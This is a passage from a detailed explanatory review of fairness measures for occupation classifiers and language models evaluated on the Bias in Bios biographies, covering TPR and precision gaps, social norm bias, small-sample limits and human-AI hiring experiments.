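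Some researchers still aim for parity. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) presents an algorithm that adjusts a trained classifier's outputs towards group parity, and tests it on Bias in Bios and other datasets. The algorithm reached smaller parity gaps than the one comparable earlier method, but did not eliminate them. In a search for existing surgeons, parity requires labeling some people incorrectly. It makes more sense where the classifier's output affects who can enter a career, as when a program decides who sees an advertisement for surgical training.

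### One classifier on three test sets

The choice of test data affects some of these measures far more than others. Orgad and Belinkov calculated nine of the measures for their RoBERTa classifier, on the original test set and on the two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. The correlations in the table are with the share of women in each occupation in the training data, and the sums are over all 28 occupations.

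| Measure | Original | Balanced by repeating biographies | Balanced by dropping biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR gap, sum | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| FPR gap, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| FPR gap, sum | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision gap, sum | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
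| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The same classifier had nearly the same TPR and FPR gaps on the balanced test sets as on the original one, but the precision correlation changed sign. On the original set, a label tended to be more reliable for the gender that dominated the occupation, but on the balanced sets it was less reliable for that gender.

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 75% of male nurses, and wrongly labels 1% of women and 0.2% of men in other occupations as nurses.

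| Test set | Precision, women | Precision, men | Precision gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nurses among 10,000 women, 100 among 10,000 men | 0.91 | 0.79 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| 100 nurses among 10,000 people of each gender | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.31 | +0.15 |

The classifier predicts "nurse" too often for women. This lowers precision only slightly in the first test set, because many of the women there are nurses. In the second set, female nurses are rare, and the 99 false positives outnumber the 90 true positives.

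Each true positive rate is calculated only from people of one gender in one occupation, so changing the numbers of people in these groups does not in itself change the TPR gap. Precision for "nurse" does depend on how many nurses and non-nurses the test set contains, because its denominator is everyone the classifier labels a nurse, whatever their actual occupation. The true positive rate could still change if the test set had a different mix of male nurses, such as more psychiatric nurses.

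The independence score fell almost to zero because balancing gave women and men the same mix of true occupations. Before balancing, even a perfect classifier would have scored above zero.

The fall in separation is more surprising, since separation also compares people within one occupation. It is partly due to the formula. The experiment reused definitions from Orgad and colleagues, which compare each gender's labels with the pooled labels of both genders, so the score depends on how many women and men are in the pool. The difference is measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is higher for one large departure than for two moderate ones. The three-occupation classifier from earlier had true positive rates of 0.90 for 1,000 female nurses and 0.75 for 100 male ones. If each label is counted as either "nurse" or "not nurse", its separation score for nurses is 0.073. With the same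 rates but equal numbers of women and men, the score would be 0.040. Orgad and Belinkov measured a fall of about 90%, compared with nearly half in this example, so something else must have contributed.

Sufficiency differs more than twelvefold between the two balanced sets. Both have equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, but the sizes of the occupations differ between them. The set balanced by repeating biographies has roughly ten times as many nurses as the set balanced by dropping them, and some labels in the smaller set may apply to only a handful of people.

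### Balanced test sets, and one measure or many

Orgad and Belinkov recommend balancing the test set because they think data for measuring a model's bias should be as unbiased as possible. Balancing does almost nothing to improve the estimate of the TPR gap and can make it less accurate. Dropping female nurses until there are only as many as the roughly 435 male nurses would raise the standard error of the nurses' gap from 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. Balancing by repeating biographies instead adds no information, and counting the copies as new people would make the confidence interval too narrow.

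The right test set for measuring precision depends on the question. A balanced test set isolates how the classifier treats women and men when both are equally common in an occupation. But a recruiter searches among real nurses, about nine in ten of whom are women in this dataset, so precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to the list the recruiter will get.

They also advise reporting many measures or justifying the choice of one. They reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that about a third did not measure any effect on a model's performance or predictions in a practical task. Only two papers used more than three such measures for a task, and most gave no reason for their choice.

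Reporting several fairness measures is useful because a method can improve one and worsen another. When Orgad and colleagues balanced the training data by repeating biographies, sufficiency improved from 9.45 to 8.32, but the summed FPR gaps rose slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. When they balanced the data by dropping biographies instead, every measure in their main comparison improved. The TPR correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.32, and sufficiency fell from 9.45 to 1.22. Because the measures agree, the evidence that dropping biographies worked is more convincing than any single measure would be.

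But when base rates differ, some measures in a long list must be above zero for any realistic classifier, so a critic can always find a bad number and a developer can usually find a good one. The list also doesn't show which number matters to the people affected. Orgad and Belinkov give the example of a program that filters CVs, where a gap in false positive rates might be more forgivable than a TPR gap, because a TPR gap means that qualified candidates of one gender miss out more often.

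This fits the approach in the Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter on models for policy decisions, which starts from social and policy goals and then looks for statistics that match them. For a recruiter looking for surgeons, the main harm is missing a surgeon, which the TPR gap measures. If the recruiter checks every name on the list, false positives waste time but do little harm. If the recruiter doesn't check the names, or starts to distrust the label for women, the precision gap matters as well.

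It is sensible to choose the main measure before seeing the results, explain the choice, and report the others as secondary. It would also help to publish the number of people of each gender for every pair of true and predicted occupations. Readers could use those 1,568 counts to calculate every measure in this section that uses only labels.

### Sixteen language models compared by total variation distance

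Kher and colleagues chose a measure that does not use true occupations. They ran their 16 models, which have from 0.36 billion to 9 billion parameters, on 30,000 biographies drawn at random from the test data. They calculated the total variation distance between the labels given to women and those given to men. A distance of 20% means that at least 20% of the women would need a different label for the two genders to have the same mix of labels. The table shows six of the models.

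| Model | Accuracy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 13.9% | 24.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 20.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | 66.9% | 27.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | 23.5% |

SmolLM2-1.7B has the smallest distance of all 16 models, but its predictions are wrong about 71% of the time. A poor classifier can have a small distance because its mistakes hide real differences between women's and men's occupations.

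The published counts of women and men in each occupation imply that a classifier with no errors would have a distance of about 23%. Nurses alone contribute almost nine points, because they make up about 9.4% of the women and 0.8% of the men. Gemma2-9B, the most accurate model, is very close to 23%, but it would look less fair than SmolLM2-1.7B to anyone who treated zero as the ideal. OLMo2-7B and Gemma2-2B exceed 23%, so their labels separate women and men more than the true occupations do, which is a better reason for concern than a distance above zero.

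Even a distance of exactly 23% would not rule out TPR gaps. The distance would stay the same if a model missed half the female surgeons but labeled an equal number of female physicians as surgeons, as long as its other errors also balanced out.

Kher and colleagues made this choice because their procedure picks the best of several models while the models are in use, when true answers may arrive late or never. A recruiter can count labels as soon as the model gives them, but has to check someone's career to learn whether the label was right. Chance also affects the distance and group parity less than it affects equality of opportunity, because both use everyone of each gender. The procedure could use equality of opportunity instead, but it would then have to wait for the true answers before updating its estimate of fairness.

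The procedure scores each model by its accuracy minus λ times its distance, where λ is the weight given to fairness. Gemma2-9B scores best until λ reaches about 2.8, where one point of distance counts as much as 2.8 points of accuracy. Qwen3-8B is then best up to about 5.1, and SmolLM2-1.7B is best beyond that. Someone who put enough weight on this kind of fairness would therefore choose a model that is useless for finding surgeons. The true occupations were available for these biographies, so one could also have calculated 28 TPR gaps per model from the same predictions.

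### When a model writes text instead of choosing a label

None of these measures applies directly when a language model writes a story about an invented nurse, because there is no label to check. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied this case with OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes a copy after each stage of training. They had four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter model write 19,200 short narratives about workers in 15 occupations.

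The prompts for half of the stories stated the worker's gender, and the researchers compared how varied and how favourable the stories about women and men were. Before any further training, the model portrayed women slightly more favourably, by 0.20 standard deviations on a measure of social regard. A university degree made a larger difference, about 0.54 standard deviations. Later training made the stories about men much more varied in content, but increased the variety of those about women less or not at all.

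In the other half, the prompt didn't specify gender, and a second model inferred the character's gender from each story. After the three later training stages, the odds of a female character were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those in the original model. A character with an even chance of being a woman in the original model would have about a 76% chance after the last stage. The differences between occupations remained, with carpenters almost always men and secretaries mostly women.

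It is hard to choose a baseline for these shares because an invented carpenter has no true gender. Gadhia and colleagues used US labour statistics, and found that the model overrepresented women relative to the workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations. They treat the statistics as a reference point, not a target. If a model made half its characters women in an occupation that is 20% female, it would depart from the workforce but treat the genders evenly, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a bias. The second model's readings also add some error. In a check on stories with a stated gender, its readings matched that gender 90.5% of the time.

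## Differences and people that the gap does not count

The fairness measures described so far compare women as a group with men as a group. A classifier could recognise 70% of surgeons of each gender, and so have no gap, even if most of the women it missed had biographies that read as typically feminine. Cheng, Mackey and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, looked for this pattern in classifiers trained on Bias in Bios. They define "social norm bias" as a link between a classifier's predictions and how closely people follow the norms for a gender.

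### Scoring how feminine a biography reads

The measurement has three steps.

1. Scrub the biographies and train a "norm scorer", a model that estimates how likely it is that the original text said "she". Women and men get equal weight within each occupation during training, so the scorer cannot succeed just by recognising nurses.
2. Take only the women in one occupation. Rank them by norm score and by the probability that the occupation classifier gives to their true occupation, and correlate the two rankings. A negative correlation for surgeons means that women with less feminine biographies tend to get higher surgeon scores.
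3. Repeat this for all 28 occupations, and correlate the 28 results with the occupations' female shares.

The final number, here called the norm correlation, is high if the classifier tends to favour women with masculine biographies in mostly male occupations and women with feminine biographies in mostly female ones.

The norm scorer predicted the pronoun correctly 68% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also compared its word weights with American undergraduates' ratings of how feminine or masculine 600 words are. The correlation was 0.68, so the scorer had learned something that people would recognise as gender norms. But scrubbing leaves words such as "husband" and "wife" in the text, and a scorer that relies on them is using a fact about someone's life rather than a feminine way of writing.

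The table shows the results for several debiasing methods, using a bag of words and averaged word embeddings.

| Method | Bag of words, RMS gap | Bag of words, norm correlation | Embeddings, RMS gap | Embeddings, norm correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted training data | 0.078 | 0.79 | 0.061 | 0.77 |
| Separate threshold for each gender | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Separate classifier for each gender | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.060 | 0.82 |
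| Penalty based on names | 0.074 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Reductions | – | – | 0.035 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial training | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Separate thresholds eliminated the RMS gap, but the norm correlation stayed at 0.80 and 0.85. In adversarial training, a second model learns to infer gender from the classifier's predictions, and the classifier learns to prevent this. This method had the lowest norm correlations but the largest gaps, so choosing a method by RMS gap alone would have ruled out the one that most reduced social norm bias.

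The two goals do not always conflict. The reductions method, which turns training into a series of problems that penalize some mistakes more than others, had a small gap and a fairly low norm correlation when used with embeddings. But its accuracy was the lowest in the table, at 88%. That is poor, because these classifiers make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each occupation, and always predicting "no" would be right 96.4% of the time on average.

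Like the gap-share correlation, the norm correlation measures how regular a pattern is, and a regular pattern can be weak. Among female professors, the correlation from step 2 was only about 0.1 with the bag of words and almost zero with embeddings. A different norm scorer could also give different results. Cheng and colleagues present their method as a way to find possible harms, not as a fixed score.

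### Why separate thresholds keep the order the same

Suppose four female surgeons get "surgeon" scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and each biography reads as more feminine than the one before. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the first two as surgeons. If it correctly labels 75% of male surgeons, an evaluator can close the gap by lowering the women's threshold to 0.3, which adds the third woman.

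The scores have not changed, so the woman with the most feminine biography still ranks last. The norm correlation depends only on the order of the scores within each occupation, and no threshold can change that order. The classifiers therefore had the same values, 0.80 and 0.85, before any debiasing.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind do not reduce social norm bias at all. This is true of the classifier's scores, but the methods can reduce the bias in its labels, which are what a recruiter sees. In the example, the classifier at first recognised both women with less feminine biographies and neither woman with a more feminine one. After the change it also recognised one of the latter, so the difference between the two pairs' true positive rates fell from 100 to 50 percentage points. An evaluator could measure this difference directly by dividing the women in each occupation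 into halves by norm score and comparing the true positive rates of the halves.

Separate thresholds also require the classifier's user to know each candidate's gender. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of research and law, notes that employers often have records of gender but rarely of attributes such as religion. Treating candidates differently because of gender could count as direct discrimination, which is hard to justify in law. The survey leaves open whether courts would accept an adjustment that only equalises true positive rates, on the ground that it compares equally qualified people.

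### Gendered words that are evidence of an occupation

One objection is that some gendered words are good evidence of a person's occupation. The norm scorer treated "computer" as slightly masculine, but a classifier can reasonably use the word to recognise software engineers.

Cheng and colleagues therefore built a second set of norm scorers from words irrelevant to the occupation. They counted a word as relevant if it was significantly more common in that occupation both among women and among men. Comparing each gender separately prevents a word from counting as relevant only because most people in the occupation are men. About 40% of the vocabulary was irrelevant to any given occupation.

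With these scorers, the norm correlation for separate thresholds fell from 0.80 to 0.52 for the bag of words and from 0.85 to 0.60 for embeddings. For adversarial training, it fell to 0.04 and 0.13. Occupational vocabulary may explain part of the original result, but it does not seem to explain all of it for the simpler classifiers. Some of the fall could also be noise, because these scorers predicted the pronoun correctly only 61% of the time.

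The result for BERT is different. Its norm correlation was between 0.46 and 0.48 with the three methods tried, but fell to between −0.05 and 0.08 when the scorers used only irrelevant words. BERT may therefore favor some women's biographies over others entirely because of words about their work. Newer language models are more like BERT than like a bag-of-words model, so the strongest findings about social norm bias may not apply to them.

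Even a relevant word can put some women at a disadvantage. If female software engineers write less often than men about computers and more often about the people who use their software, a classifier that relies on the word "computer" will miss more of the women. Whether that is unfair depends on why the biographies differ, which the word lists cannot show.

The study also covered only women, so it does not show whether a male nurse with a masculine biography is at a disadvantage compared with other male nurses. The first-name experiment by An and colleagues suggests that differences within a gender can matter, since two women with different names could get different labels for the same biography.

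### People who are neither "he" nor "she"

Because Bias in Bios has only two gender labels, Cheng and colleagues searched the web for biographies with pronouns such as "they", "xe" and "hir". "They" usually refers to several people, so the researchers checked a sample of 2,000 such biographies by hand. Professor, with 21, was the only occupation with more than 20 usable biographies.

Among those 21 professors, the rank correlation between norm score and professor score was between 0.29 and 0.36, depending on the method. With so few people, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.34 is about −0.1 to 0.7, so the true value could well be zero. A study would need about 65 biographies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

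The sample is also too small to estimate a TPR gap precisely. If a classifier labelled 80% of these professors correctly, the margin of error on that rate would be about 17 percentage points, even though professor is the largest occupation in the dataset.

The usual scrubbing list deletes "he", "she" and related words but not "they", "xe" or the title "Mx". A scrubbed biography of a nonbinary person could therefore still contain their pronouns, giving the classifier information that it does not have about anyone else. Besides collecting more biographies of nonbinary people, an evaluator would need to extend the list before comparing them with women and men.

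### More than two groups

A gap is one rate minus another, so an evaluator with three or more groups has to decide which rates to subtract. The evaluator could subtract the lowest rate from the highest, which is easy to explain, but this difference grows with the number of groups. If the true rate were 80% for everyone and each group had 100 test biographies, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 4.5 points with two groups, 8 with four and 12 with ten. The evaluator could instead publish the difference between every pair of groups. Four groups have six pairs, which makes 168 gaps over 28 occupations.

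Combining gender with race matters because separate gaps for each can both be zero while the combined groups differ. Suppose an occupation has 100 people in each of these groups:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First racial group | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Second racial group | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The gender gap and the race gap are both zero, but in the second group, women's true positive rate is 20 points lower than men's.

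To measure this in Bias in Bios, an evaluator would need reliable race labels, which the dataset does not have. Romanov and colleagues inferred race from names, but such guesses may be wrong more often for some groups than for others. Kaya and Bogers raise the same problem about inferring gender from first names, which may fail more often for applicants from some cultural backgrounds. Such errors could distort the rates for the groups that the evaluator wants to protect.

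Small sample sizes are a further obstacle. The test set has about 506 female surgeons. If 5% of them belonged to a particular racial minority, that would be 25 women, and the margin of error on their true positive rate would be about ±20 points. At a true positive rate of 80%, measuring a gap to within 10 points takes about 120 people in each group, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 490.

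Some researchers instead set a minimum number of biographies. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026), which studies classifiers that output a set of likely answers, keeps an occupation only if it has at least 200 test biographies of each gender. The ten occupations it uses are all large. Applied to the whole dataset, the same rule would exclude at least nine of the 28 occupations, including dietitians, pastors and rappers, even without dividing the biographies by race.

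Race is only one of the missing attributes. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* lists 20 datasets used in hiring research. Six include race or ethnicity, and none includes disability, religion or sexual orientation. Job seekers often mention disability, appearance and location when they talk about unfair recruitment, according to *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025).

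### Is the stated job title the true occupation?

The true positive rate assumes that the evaluator knows each person's occupation. Bias in Bios takes the occupation from a sentence on a web page saying that someone "is a" surgeon or a poet. The sentence may be out of date, exaggerated or incomplete. Someone who operates on patients and also teaches at a university could truthfully be called a surgeon or a professor, but only one label counts as correct.

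If such errors are equally common for women and men, they mostly shrink the measured gap. Suppose 10% of the people labelled as surgeons of each gender are really something else, and the classifier predicts "surgeon" for the same share of these mislabelled women as of the mislabelled men. The measured gap would then be 90% of the true one, so a true gap of −16.5 points would be measured as about −14.9.

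Label errors that differ by gender can create a gap. For example, a classifier might recognise 70% of real surgeons of each gender and wrongly predict "surgeon" for 10% of the people mislabelled as surgeons. If 15% of the women's labels and 5% of the men's were wrong, the measured rates would be 61% and 67%, a gap of −6 points where none exists. The opposite pattern could hide a real gap. Checking a few hundred biographies per gender by hand in one occupation would show whether the error rates are similar.

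*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* warns against treating target labels as the truth, particularly when using measures that, like the TPR gap, compare people with the same label. The warning mainly concerns ratings of qualities such as commitment or communication skills. A stated job title is a much more reliable label than a stranger's rating of how employable someone looks in a video.

### Different work under the same title

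Women and men with the same title may do different work. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of surgeons in most specialties but only 50% in one that it confuses with another occupation, whatever the surgeon's gender. If 60% of the women and 20% of the men work in that specialty, the true positive rates are 62% and 74%. The overall gap is −12 points, although there is no gap within any specialty. If the women worked mostly in the specialties that are easier to classify, the same effect could hide a gap within specialties.

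The problem may be especially large for professors, because the dataset puts professors of every subject under one title. A classifier might mistake a professor of nursing for a nurse and a professor of computer science for a software engineer. The gap for professors then depends partly on which subjects women and men teach.

De-Arteaga and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. They also note that they cannot be sure people wrote their own biographies, so some differences in the text may come from how colleagues or publicists describe women. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, make the general point that with natural text it is hard to tell whether a bias comes from the model or the data.

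A gap caused by specialties still matters to a recruiter, because the classifier misses a larger share of the women than of the men. Removing gender from the model's representations would not do much to close a gap with this cause, but more training examples from the difficult specialty might.

### Old biographies and missing pages

The biographies come from web pages collected between 2014 and 2018, and a classifier's gap could be larger or smaller on current ones. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* uses the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate how a sudden change in the labour market can make a fairness test obsolete. The age of the data matters less when researchers compare two debiasing methods, because they test both on the same biographies.

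The biographies are old enough that language models may have been trained on some of them. A model that had memorised a biography's opening sentence could predict the occupation without relying on the rest. That would raise the true positive rate for both genders and could hide a gap that would appear with people whose biographies were not in the training data.

"Bias in Bios" acknowledges that people with online biographies differ from the workforce as a whole and that its dataset does not include every biography on the internet, but says that neither fact is likely to undermine its findings. This is reasonable for the finding that gaps exist and tend to follow an occupation's gender balance. It is less convincing for the size of any one gap, because surgeons without an online biography, for example, might be easier or harder to recognise than those with one.

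Vanished pages are a smaller concern. The *Null It Out* copy is missing 1.4% of the biographies overall. If female surgeons had lost the same share, the bag-of-words classifier's true positive rate for them would change by less than one percentage point, even if it had misclassified every missing woman. If pages vanished at random, the losses would only make the measured gaps less precise.

### Naming a job and choosing whom to hire

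Researchers still use Bias in Bios as a stand-in for hiring. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) audits models that match people with jobs. It uses Bias in Bios because the dataset's natural, "resume-adjacent" text is closer to what such systems read than the short artificial sentences in other bias tests. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) tells a language model that it is an HR expert, then asks it to pick the person's occupation from a list.

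Biographies resemble CVs, so they are a defensible choice of text, but naming a person's occupation is not a hiring decision, even when the model is told that it is an HR expert. Employers usually choose among people who already have the right occupation. If data scientists compete for a data science job, a classifier that labelled all of them correctly would have no TPR gap, but it would not help the employer choose. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tests hiring decisions more directly, with invented candidates from 76 occupations who compete for vacancies in their own field.

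De-Arteaga and colleagues had an earlier stage in mind, so *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* lists the dataset under "sourcing", the search for possible candidates. How much a gap matters at that stage depends on how recruiters use the classifier's output.

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when people use a classifier's advice. Paid online workers saw eight biographies, four from each of two easily confused occupations, such as surgeon and physician. They had to pick the four people in one specified occupation. Each set had equal numbers of women and men in both occupations. Some workers chose alone, and others saw recommendations from a bag-of-words classifier, a neural network or a program that chose at random.

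People working alone found 52% to 61% of the right candidates, depending on the occupation, while guessing would have found 50%. With advice from the bag-of-words classifier, they found 66% to 75%. The table shows the TPR gaps for two of the six occupations.

| Who chose | Surgeons | Paralegals |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| Bag of words alone | −0.16 | +0.23 |
| People advised by bag of words | −0.16 | +0.15 |
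| Neural network alone | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| People advised by neural network | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| People advised at random | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the bag-of-words classifier passed its bias on to people, while the neural network reduced people's bias. People also followed wrong advice from the bag-of-words classifier more often (70% to 81% of cases) than wrong advice from the network (50% to 66%). The researchers suggest that the bag-of-words classifier's reasoning is easier to understand, but the workers saw only its recommendations, not the reasons for them.

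The result for random advice weakens the conclusion about surgeons. Random advice cannot pass on a gender bias, yet the gap with it was −0.13, close to the −0.16 with the bag of words. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.035, so the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The evidence for paralegals is a little better, since the gap was +0.15 with the bag of words and +0.07 with random advice.

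Even here, the workers were identifying people's occupations, not judging who would do a job best. Peng and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real recruiters.
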